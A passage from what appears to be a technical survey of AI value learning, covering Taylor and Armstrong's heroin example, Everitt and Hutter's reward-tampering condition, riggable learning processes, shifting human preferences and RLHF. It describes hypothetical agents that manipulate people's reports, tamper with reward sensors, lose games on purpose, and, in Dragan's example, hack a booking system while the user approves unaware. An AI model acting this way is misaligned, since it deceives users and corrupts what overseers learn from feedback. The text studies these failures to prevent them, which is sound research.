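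The benefit depends on having the right model. When the machine treated biased people as noisily rational, it did much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to keep its prior. The machine in the peanut example also ended up further from the truth than it started.

A machine whose model of the person had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single bias with a known formula. Real people have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet, so a designer can't be sure of choosing even the right kind of bias.

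## Agents that learn with one human model and plan with another

Unlike a machine that only watches people, an assistant can affect the evidence it learns from, because what people say and do depends partly on what it has just done. An online discussion in September 2016 shows how an assistant can have a reason to manufacture evidence if it learns with one human model and plans with another. This combination seems sensible when the designer has a rationality model that can infer utilities but forecasts behaviour badly, and a predictive model that forecasts well but contains no utilities.

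### How the discussion began

The discussion followed a post in which Stuart Armstrong argued that assistance games, then called CIRL, would not prevent manipulation. If a machine models a person as perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what the person does, it can force them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought giving the machine many models of rationality wouldn't help, because it would steer the choice between them in the same way.

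Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, objected that CIRL treats the person's utility function as a historical fact, which the machine can discover but can't change. Armstrong replied with an example in which a machine forces heroin on someone, who then confirms that they want it. A machine that assumes the person is rational must infer that they like heroin when someone forces it on them.

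Taylor agreed that a machine could draw the wrong conclusion after giving the drug. But she argued that a CIRL machine wouldn't foresee the person's answer, and so would have no reason to give the drug.

### The heroin example

In Taylor's example, the prior probability that the person likes heroin is 0.4. The drug gives a utility of 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who dislikes it, and going without gives 0 to both. Afterwards the person says whether they like heroin. Under the rationality model, this report is correct 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug.

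Taylor gave these inputs and concluded that the machine would not give the drug. She didn't write out the scores and posteriors, but they follow from her numbers:

1. Giving the drug is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, and refraining is worth 0.
2. The machine expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, whatever it does.
3. That report would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73. The opposite report would lower it to 0.08 / 0.56, or 0.14.
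4. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how likely the machine thinks each report is, is 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.40, which equals the prior.

The machine therefore has nothing to gain by giving the drug. It expects to learn the same amount either way, and it can't expect the report to move its belief in a particular direction.

This machine is a single-model agent, because it uses $Q$ both to interpret the report and to forecast it. The forecast is wrong, because someone who has just had heroin will say they like it. Armstrong answered that he was allowing the machine to predict this in advance, and Taylor tried to write down the design Armstrong had in mind.

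### The two-model formula

Taylor's reconstruction keeps the prior $Q(U)$ and the rationality model $Q(a \mid U, m)$, where $m$ is the machine's action and $a$ is the person's response. It adds a separate predictive model, $P(a \mid m)$, and a forecast $P(w \mid m, a)$ of the resulting state of the world, $w$. The machine scores each possible action as follows:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_a P(a \mid m) \sum_w P(w \mid m, a) \sum_U Q(U \mid a, m)\,U(w)$$

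The machine uses $P$ to forecast the person's response, then forecasts the resulting state of the world. It uses $Q$ to work out what it would believe about the person's utilities after that response, and scores the state by that updated belief. It then takes the action with the highest average score.

Suppose $P$ gives a probability of 100% to "I like it" after the drug and 0% without it. Taylor's inputs then give these results for the two designs:

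| | Single-model agent | Two-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of "I like it" after the drug | 44% | 100% |
| Forecast of "I like it" without the drug | 44% | 0% |
| Expected posterior that the person likes heroin, if it gives the drug | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Expected posterior, if it refrains | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Score for giving the drug | −1 | 2.3 |
| Score for refraining | 0 | 0 |

The two-model agent gives the drug because it scores the outcome by the belief it will hold afterwards, which gives 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3. Before acting, though, it believes the person probably dislikes heroin, and it already knows what the person will say, so hearing the report should not change its belief. It updates anyway because it learns with $Q$, under which the report is 80% reliable evidence, even though $P$ predicts the same report whatever the person likes.

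The expected posterior therefore depends on the agent's action. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the average posterior must equal the prior. A later section covers the formal conditions under which an agent cannot steer its beliefs this way.

The choice also depends on how reliable the designer assumes people's reports to be. These are the scores for giving the drug:

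| Assumed reliability | Posterior after "I like it" | Two-model score | Single-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.1 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 2.3 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 4.3 | −1 |

The two-model agent gives the drug if it treats the person's report as more than 60% reliable, because the report then outweighs the prior probability of 0.6 that the person dislikes heroin. So a designer who trusts people's reports more gives this agent a stronger reason to produce a false one. The agent can give the drug even if the forecast is uncertain. With 80% reliability, it does so whenever the probability under $P$ that the person will say "I like it" after the drug is above about 61%.

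### Whether anyone would build it

Taylor called the reconstructed design "really weird" and said it was inconsistent with the research on IRL and CIRL. As far as she knew, nobody had advocated it as a good way to learn human values. She wrote that if Armstrong had this design in mind, he should make clear that he was criticising a different model.

Four months earlier, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had published a formula of the same form in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. It describes an agent that forecasts its reward signal with one distribution and infers utilities from that signal with another. They proved that this agent scores every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does, so it has the same incentive to tamper with its reward sensor. But they introduced it only to show what their own proposal had to avoid, which is consistent with Taylor's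 remark.

Christiano also asked what a designer would gain from a second model. Normally there is one model, in which the person's values are hidden causes of their behaviour. He argued that if $Q$ is bad, the machine will do badly anyway, and the designer should improve $Q$ or give up on the approach.

He also had an argument that a single Bayesian model can't produce manipulation, even if it is badly wrong. Suppose the model treats people as perfectly reliable, and the machine could easily make someone say that they like death. There are two cases:

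- The machine doesn't recognise that its action affects what the person says. It would then believe the statement, but it has no reason to take the action in order to produce it.
- The machine recognises the effect. It then knows that the statement isn't evidence about the person's values, so producing it achieves nothing.

The two-model agent is a case in between, though Christiano could see none. $P$ includes the effect of the action on the statement, while $Q$ leaves it out. His argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that keeps the two models separate, though it is a good reason not to build one.

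Christiano named two other ways the problem could arise. The designer could specify how the machine should update on each observation without deriving the update from a model, or could make the person's values depend on what the machine does. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later studied a general class of learning processes that includes both. They called a process "riggable" if the agent can push the process's average result in a chosen direction.

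### The delivery robot

Christiano had already described a related fault in a post on Arbital. In his example, a robot has to deliver an item and assigns a 60% chance to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch and could correct the robot.

Suppose a detour around the restaurant reduces the reward by 0.1. A simple robot adopts the most likely reward function and maximises it, while expecting to switch if the user corrects it. Passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 under the "home" reward function, because there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. The detour is worth 0.9, so the robot avoids the user.

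In this post's Bayesian framework, Christiano prefers to fix the problem with a single joint distribution over observations and utility functions. The robot scores its plans using everything it will have observed, including future corrections. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1, because the user will make sure the item goes to the right place, while the detour is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot now has a reason to seek the user out.

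Armstrong replied that this depends on how the designer defines the right answer. If home delivery counts as correct whenever the user answers "home", and going home takes less energy, the robot will try to force the user to say "home". Christiano thought this definition unnatural. In a sensible causal model, what the user says is an effect of what the user already prefers, so the robot can change the answer without changing the preference. He said people usually assume values are fixed before the agent's first action. Armstrong accepted that this assumption would remove the problem, but thought it was hard to satisfy and that most proposals for learning values violated it.

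Theorists still make this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference differ from one round to the next, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins.

### A consistent model with bent utilities

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. In the failure he had in mind, $Q$ assumes that people always act optimally, and $P$ predicts that someone will take more heroin if a machine forces it on them but not otherwise. A utility function on which people like heroin when it has been forced on them resolves the apparent disagreement, because it makes both patterns of behaviour optimal. He gave a similar example of a person held at gunpoint who says they are perfectly happy. A sensible model treats this as a lie, but a model of perfect rationality implies that people enjoy being threatened.

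Armstrong caused part of the confusion by continuing to describe $P$ and $Q$ as separate objects when he answered Christiano. His follow-up post, *Heroin model*, removed the ambiguity by using a single joint distribution, with utilities that the machine can't influence.

In this model, the machine either forces heroin on a person or leaves them alone. The person has five possible responses, ranging from strongly seeking the drug to strongly avoiding it. They strongly seek it if the machine forced it on them and mildly avoid it otherwise.

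The machine considers five simple utility functions, from a strong liking for heroin to a strong dislike. Under a strong dislike, forcing the drug on the person has utility −2 and leaving them alone has utility 2. The machine also considers 20 compound functions that change with its action. Its rationality model is that the person always acts according to their utility function.

At first, the machine assigns 90% of its prior probability to the person mildly or strongly disliking heroin. Forcing the drug on them then scores below −1.15 and leaving them alone scores above 1.15, so the machine leaves them alone. Next, it learns how people actually respond when they are forced to take heroin and when they are not. The only candidate utility function that fits is a strong liking for heroin after being forced to take it and a mild dislike otherwise. Under it, forcing the drug is worth 2 and leaving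 the person alone is worth 1, so the machine forces the drug on them.

Better predictions have made the machine behave worse, and more data won't help, because behaviour alone can't refute the assumption that people are perfectly rational. Armstrong attributes the failure to a wrong model of rationality. In his view, forced heroin overrides people's real preferences, so they would seek more of it whatever their utility function was. A machine that modelled this would learn nothing about their preferences from the craving. It would learn only from people it had left alone, who mildly avoid the drug. With Armstrong's prior, forcing the drug on people would then score below zero, so the machine wouldn't do it.

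### Where the 2 and the 1 come from

The discussion below *Heroin model* exposed a weakness in the example. The person never chooses whether the machine forces the drug on them, so their behaviour can't show which of the two situations is better for them. Subtracting 1,000 from every utility in the forced case would leave their behaviour unchanged, but the machine would then never force the drug. The prior therefore determines which set of utilities the machine uses.

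One commenter illustrates this with a drug whose only effect is to relieve its own withdrawal symptoms. It is rational for someone who has taken the drug to want more, even though starting was a mistake and it is rational for others to avoid it.

Armstrong treated strong craving as evidence that the forced case was worth more. The main critic in the discussion asked why it wasn't evidence that going without had become worse, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

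The same critic also considered the version from the original discussion, in which the person supposedly likes heroin only if an unrelated event $X$ happens, and the machine causes $X$ whenever it gives the drug. If $X$ were a light coming on, a rational person who was better off with the light on would try to switch it on. If the person never touches the switch, the machine should infer that they are about equally well off either way, so it gains nothing by causing $X$.

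This reply requires that the person can affect $X$ and that the machine treats their inaction as a choice. In Armstrong's model, the person's five possible responses don't include asking the machine to force the drug on them. If they did, hardly anyone asking for this would count against the compound utility function. So the example shows that consistency doesn't rule out an agent forcing drugs on people, because the decision can depend on a comparison that the data don't settle. It doesn't show that a consistent agent will generally do so.

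### Telling the two failures apart

The two-model agent and the agent in *Heroin model* both give the drug, but for different reasons. The two-model agent holds two inconsistent models and expects its action to change what it believes. The inconsistency can be seen before the agent acts, because its expected posterior is 0.73 for one action and 0.14 for the other. Planning with $Q$ alone removes this inconsistency.

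The second agent is certain of the compound utility function before it acts and stays certain whatever it does. Its forecasts are also correct, so neither test would reveal a problem. Fixing the agent requires changing the rationality model or the prior.

The argument over whether the second agent "manipulates" the person is partly about words. According to its own model, the agent only gives the person what they want. But if heroin actually overrides people's preferences, the agent behaves just like one that changes them deliberately. Armstrong expected such an agent to go further and offer an addicted person more heroin for saying that their true reward function is whichever one the agent names. His critic predicted that a precise version of this argument would be visibly flawed, and pointed out that addiction can make people harder to satisfy, for example if they demand twice as much heroin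 as the agent can supply.

### What the single-model agent gives up

The single-model agent in Taylor's example refrains from giving the drug because it combines a reasonable prior with a false forecast. It expects the human to say "I like it" 44% of the time with or without the drug, but the true figures are close to 100% with it and 0% without it. A machine that plans pain relief after surgery couldn't use such forecasts, because it needs to anticipate that a patient may ask for more of an addictive drug.

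The agent is also safe from only one kind of error. If a doctor gives the person heroin and the agent then hears "I like it", its belief rises to 0.73 and it rates another dose at 2.3. Taylor conceded that the agent would draw this conclusion after the fact. She also asked Armstrong whether he was worried that the bad forecasts would eventually lead the AI to replace its model with another one.

Designers have good reason to correct bad predictions of human behaviour. When a noisily rational model predicted Minecraft players poorly, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a better simulated person and trained the whole assistant on it. The assistant learned to estimate both the person's goal and their next action from the same simulated games, so its estimates approximate a single joint model.

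A later developer could easily break that link by retraining only the action forecasts on recordings of real users. This would be convenient because such recordings show what people did but rarely what they wanted. The assistant would then predict people's actions with one model and interpret those actions with another, as in Taylor's formula.

The safer correction is to change $Q$ itself. In the heroin example, the designer can specify that anyone who has had the drug will say "I like it", whatever their utilities. The forecast after the drug is then correct, the report no longer changes the agent's belief, and giving the drug still scores −1. But the designer must already know that the drug, not the person's preference, produces the report, because the agent can't learn this from behaviour alone.

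A looser version of the same split exists in current AI systems. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argues that a language model may predict quite accurately what people would object to, while developers train it to maximise reward from a separate model fitted to human feedback. In one of her hypothetical examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The language model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and approves. Unlike Taylor's agent, this model need not update beliefs about the user's utilities as it acts. But it could predict both that the user will approve and that they would object if they knew about the hack, and the feedback would still reward it.

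## Conditions that stop an agent from steering what it learns

The two-model agent gives the drug because it can choose what it will later believe about the person. In May 2016 Everitt and Hutter proposed a condition that removes this choice. Their agent learns from a reward signal instead of a person's behaviour. A judge looks at the state of the world, $w$, and sends the agent that state's utility as a number. The agent doesn't know the judge's utility function, so it treats its reading of the signal, $r$, as evidence about that function. But it may be able to tamper with its sensor so that the reading differs from what the judge sent.

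Like the two-model agent, this one forecasts with $P$ and infers utilities with $Q$, which Everitt and Hutter call $B$ and $C$. Without any safeguard, it scores an action $m$ by Taylor's formula, with the reading in place of the person's response:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_w P(w \mid m) \sum_r P(r \mid w) \sum_U Q(U \mid w, r)\,U(w)$$

### Making the two models agree

The safeguard is to allow only actions after which $P$ and $Q$ give the same forecast of the evidence. For every state $w$ that the action might lead to, and every reading $r$, it requires

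$$P(r \mid w) = Q(r \mid w), \quad \text{where} \quad Q(r \mid w) = \sum_U Q(U)\,Q(r \mid w, U)$$

Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency-preserving. After any of them, the expected posterior equals the prior:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_r P(r \mid w)\,Q(U \mid w, r) &= \sum_r P(r \mid w)\,\frac{Q(U)\,Q(r \mid w, U)}{Q(r \mid w)} \\
&= Q(U) \sum_r Q(r \mid w, U) = Q(U)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies Bayes' rule. In the second, $P(r \mid w)$ and $Q(r \mid w)$ cancel because the condition makes them equal, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1.

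The score of an allowed action therefore reduces to $\sum_w P(w \mid m) \sum_U Q(U)\,U(w)$. This sum doesn't depend on the reading, so the agent gains nothing by changing what its sensor reports. It can still learn from the reading it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing the milk should change your belief that there is milk but deciding to look shouldn't.

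Everitt and Hutter advise against dropping the condition and using the shorter formula directly for agents that act more than once. If $Q(U)$ stays the same, the agent never learns. If $Q(U)$ changes after each reading, the agent maximises a different utility function at every step, which gives it a reason to stop its later self from learning.

### A chess player that can change its sensor

In one example, an agent chooses between a neutral chess position, worth 0, and losing. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. It can also choose what its sensor does.

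| Action | $P$ of reading 1 | $Q$ of reading 1 | Allowed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor reverses the sign | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Lose, sensor always shows 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |

Without the condition, the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor show 1. It then becomes certain that the judge wanted it to lose. With the condition, it chooses the neutral position.

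The third row differs from the paper, which lists sign reversal as an allowed action. By the paper's own definition, sign reversal is allowed only in the neutral position, where the reading is 0 either way. This matters because an agent that could reverse the sign would rather lose than stay neutral.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings: intact, sign reversed, always −3 and always 3. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent didn't need to be told which actions counted as tampering. It chose only allowed actions, and under most settings of the simulation these all left the sensor intact.

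For this to work, $P$ and $Q$ must agree whenever the sensor is intact. The designer can arrange this by finding a few states where the sensor certainly works, and solving for the prior that makes the forecasts match:

$$P(r \mid w) = \sum_U Q(U)\,Q(r \mid w, U)$$

In the chess example, $P$ assigns probability 2/3 to a reading of −1 after an honest loss. Only one of the utility functions produces that reading, so its prior must be 2/3. The neutral position wouldn't help determine the prior, because both functions give it 0. The simulation had ten utility functions and seven possible readings, and two well-chosen states were enough to recover the whole prior.

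### Why the condition fails on the heroin example

Everitt and Hutter expected their approach to extend to inverse reinforcement learning, with a person's actions replacing the reading, but left this to future work. In the heroin example, the probability of "I like it" under $Q$ is 44% whatever the agent does, while under $P$ it is 100% after the drug and 0% without it. Neither action meets the condition, and the theory assumes that at least one does, so it gives the agent no guidance here.

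A different prior can't fix this. If the prior probability that the person likes heroin is $q$, then $Q$ assigns "I like it" a probability of $0.2 + 0.6q$. Matching a forecast of 0% would require $q = -1/3$, and matching 100% would require $q = 4/3$. The error is in the rationality model, which the method for extracting a prior takes as given.

With a reward signal, the designer knows how honest evidence relates to utility, because the judge sends the utility itself. Nobody knows exactly how a person's behaviour relates to their utilities, so $P$ and $Q$ will usually disagree even when the agent hasn't tampered with anything. In the tea and coffee example, $Q$ predicts coffee on 80% of mornings but the record shows 90%, so the condition would forbid the machine even from passively observing.

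Requiring only approximate agreement, which Everitt and Hutter list as an open question, wouldn't reliably rule out tampering, because the size of the disagreement doesn't measure tampering. In the heroin example, the forecasts differ by 56 percentage points with the drug and 44 without it, so a tolerance of 50 points would allow only the right action. If the prior were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the two gaps would swap, and the same tolerance would allow only the drug.

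The condition can also be too permissive. The agent in *Heroin model* learns and plans with a single joint distribution, so its forecasts agree and every action satisfies the condition, including forcing heroin on someone. The condition stops an agent from steering its beliefs, but it doesn't correct a belief that comes from a wrong rationality model.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues studied agents that learn and act over many steps. They define a learning process as any rule that takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each reward function. The rule need not come from Bayes' theorem. They then distinguish two properties:

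- A process is **unriggable** if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. This must hold from every point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable.
- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's observations merely reveal those facts.

The two-model agent's learning process is riggable because the agent's expected belief depends on whether it gives the drug. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

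Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 by the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor one. The same rule can have different properties depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Process |
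|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right answer is fixed before the child asks, and either parent reveals it. If their answers are independent, they may disagree, and then the child's choice of parent determines its career. The child can't exploit that choice because it doesn't know who would say "banker". In the last row it does know, so it picks the mother and gets the easier reward function.

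A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it expects a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. Yet a committed banker and a committed doctor would both rather have asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice like this. They also proved that any riggable process would lead to such a choice if we replaced its reward functions with suitable others.

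Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

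The paper also proves a partial converse. If we allow enough possible environments and some strange reward functions, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. With the independent parents, for example, the substitute process gives the world where both say "banker" a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. It gives worlds where the parents disagree an equal mix of the two. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the reward functions of the two remaining worlds average to the banker function.

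This converse does not guarantee good behaviour, because the original process and its substitute lead to the same best actions. A chess player with the substitute process would still swap its rewards and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process is useful only if it attaches a sensible reward function to each environment.

### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an agent whose goal is written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. Their method has the agent pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, so changing the paper doesn't change its goal.

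More generally, the designer chooses a default policy. The right reward function is the one that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that default:

$$\eta(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,\rho(R \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment, $\pi_0$ is the default policy, $h$ is a complete history and $\rho$ is the original learning process. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can't change what would have happened, though they can help the agent find it out.

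The researchers tested this in a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. Taking the money is worth 10 to a banker, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches and weighs the two careers equally until then. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. After training each agent 1,000 times, they compared the true rewards of the policies the agents settled on:

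| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Obeys the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| One coin toss decides both | Obeys the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

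In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but has to visit her before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so by its own count it earns 4.9. The result in the third row is partly due to the scoring, because the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and the standard agent had no reason to prefer it.

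The counterfactual method also gives the right answer in the heroin example, where the consistency condition allowed nothing. Suppose the default is to leave the person alone. $P$ correctly forecasts that they would then say they dislike heroin, which lowers the probability that they like it to 0.14. Giving the drug is then worth 0.14 × 5 − 0.86 × 5, or about −3.6, so the agent doesn't give it. $Q$ is as inaccurate as before, but the agent can no longer choose which report to learn from. With the same default, the agent in *Heroin model* would learn only from how people behave when nobody forces the drug on them.

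What the agent learns depends heavily on the default. If the default were for a nurse to give the drug, the agent would learn from the craving again. The agent also needs accurate forecasts of events that never happen, which are hard to check. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A counterfactual agent also ignores any change of mind that its own actions caused. If someone comes to love opera because the assistant played it to them, the agent ignores that preference because they would never have asked for opera under the default.

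### When the person's values really change

The opera lover is a problem for every method so far, because each assumes there is one right utility function to find. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. A designer could declare that Alice's original preferences are the right ones. The target would then be fixed in advance, but only because the designer had chosen her earlier preferences over her later ones.

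Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by letting the person's reward function change from step to step, partly in response to what the machine does. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. We can't determine from these scores which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks welcome, such as a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones.

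They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count:

| Rule | Preferences used to score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
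| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Can't improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still allows some harmful influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
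| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The "natural shifts" rule resembles the counterfactual method because it uses the preferences a person would have developed if the machine had done nothing. The machine can't alter those preferences, so it can't steer what it learns, but it can still have a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he never acts on it and would hate being one. A machine that scores outcomes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek, once a poet, would score each step at −10.

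Limiting how far ahead the machine plans helps in some cases and hurts in others. Carroll and colleagues studied settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. They proved that a machine that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change if the changed person would be easier to satisfy in the long run. Planning only one step ahead would spare Bob, because the first helping scores −100. But it would favour clickbait, which scores well now and erodes the user's trust later.

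ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Of these policies, it picks one that no other can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. Unlike the consistency condition, it always leaves the machine at least one option, because inaction passes. In Bob's case inaction is the only option, because the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories at all.

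Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this makes the rule close to trivial because inaction always satisfies it. That is slightly too strong, since inaction fails the rule if another policy is better by one reward function and no worse by the rest. But they are probably right that such policies will be rare when a person's possible future selves disagree. For example, an AI tutor or therapist is meant to change people, and some possible version of the student or patient may always object.

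One approach is to separate changes in people's values from discoveries about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that if people only learn over time what they wanted all along, the machine can still aim at a fixed target. On this view, someone who comes to love opera always had a taste for it but hadn't heard any. The paper contrasts this with genuine value change, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. In that case, the machine has nothing further to discover, and somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

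Recent experiments suggest that this is already a practical question. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot tried to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. Short conversations shifted those judgements, and the shift lasted at least 14 days. The chatbot was meant to persuade, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants usually have this effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models temporarily moved people's value priorities towards personal concerns.

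Researchers who want to count harmful changes need a test for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. This seems a reasonable way to sort transcripts, but it would be risky as a training target, because a machine could pass the test by making people feel, as Bob the conspiracy theorist might, that their new values are their own.

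Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how a machine may change people instead of telling it whose preferences to maximise. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person would object to the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. On its own, that cap has the same weakness as the "final" rule. In one of Carroll and colleagues' versions of Alice's story, the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with junk food, and she has no complaints at the end. Kanwal and Tran intend other limits, including one on manipulation, to prevent such cases. Their framework is a sketch, and the designer still has to set a number for how much change each limit allows.

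## The human model inside language-model training

Developers of language models mostly rely on a much simpler human model than those in the last few sections. They usually train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their choices train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
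3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of stage 1.

The rater's choice is the observed behaviour, and the reward model is the inferred utility function.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, the developer needs a rationality model. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

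$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the log loss on the raters' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't alone show whether a good poem is worth more than a good medical answer.

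Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the same formula without training a separate reward model. Both methods assume that all raters share one utility function, see everything relevant about what they judge, and make fewer errors as the difference in value between the options grows.

### Raters who want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In their example, 80% of the users come from high-income families and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% need it badly. Leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone.

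| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of including the information | −1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Chance of preferring the answer that includes it | 27% | Almost 100% | 42% |

Including the information has higher average utility than leaving it out, but it wins only 42% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.34 lower. Every user in this example follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the error comes from fitting one utility function to two groups. Low-income students care ten times as much as high-income students about whether the information is included, but they can at most choose the same answer every time, which limits how much their stronger preference affects the scores.

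Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income "hidden context", because it affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that training with hidden context also produces the ranking by average win rate described earlier, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The Borda count matches that ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, but the grant example does not meet this condition because people disagree only about including the information.

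Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ is

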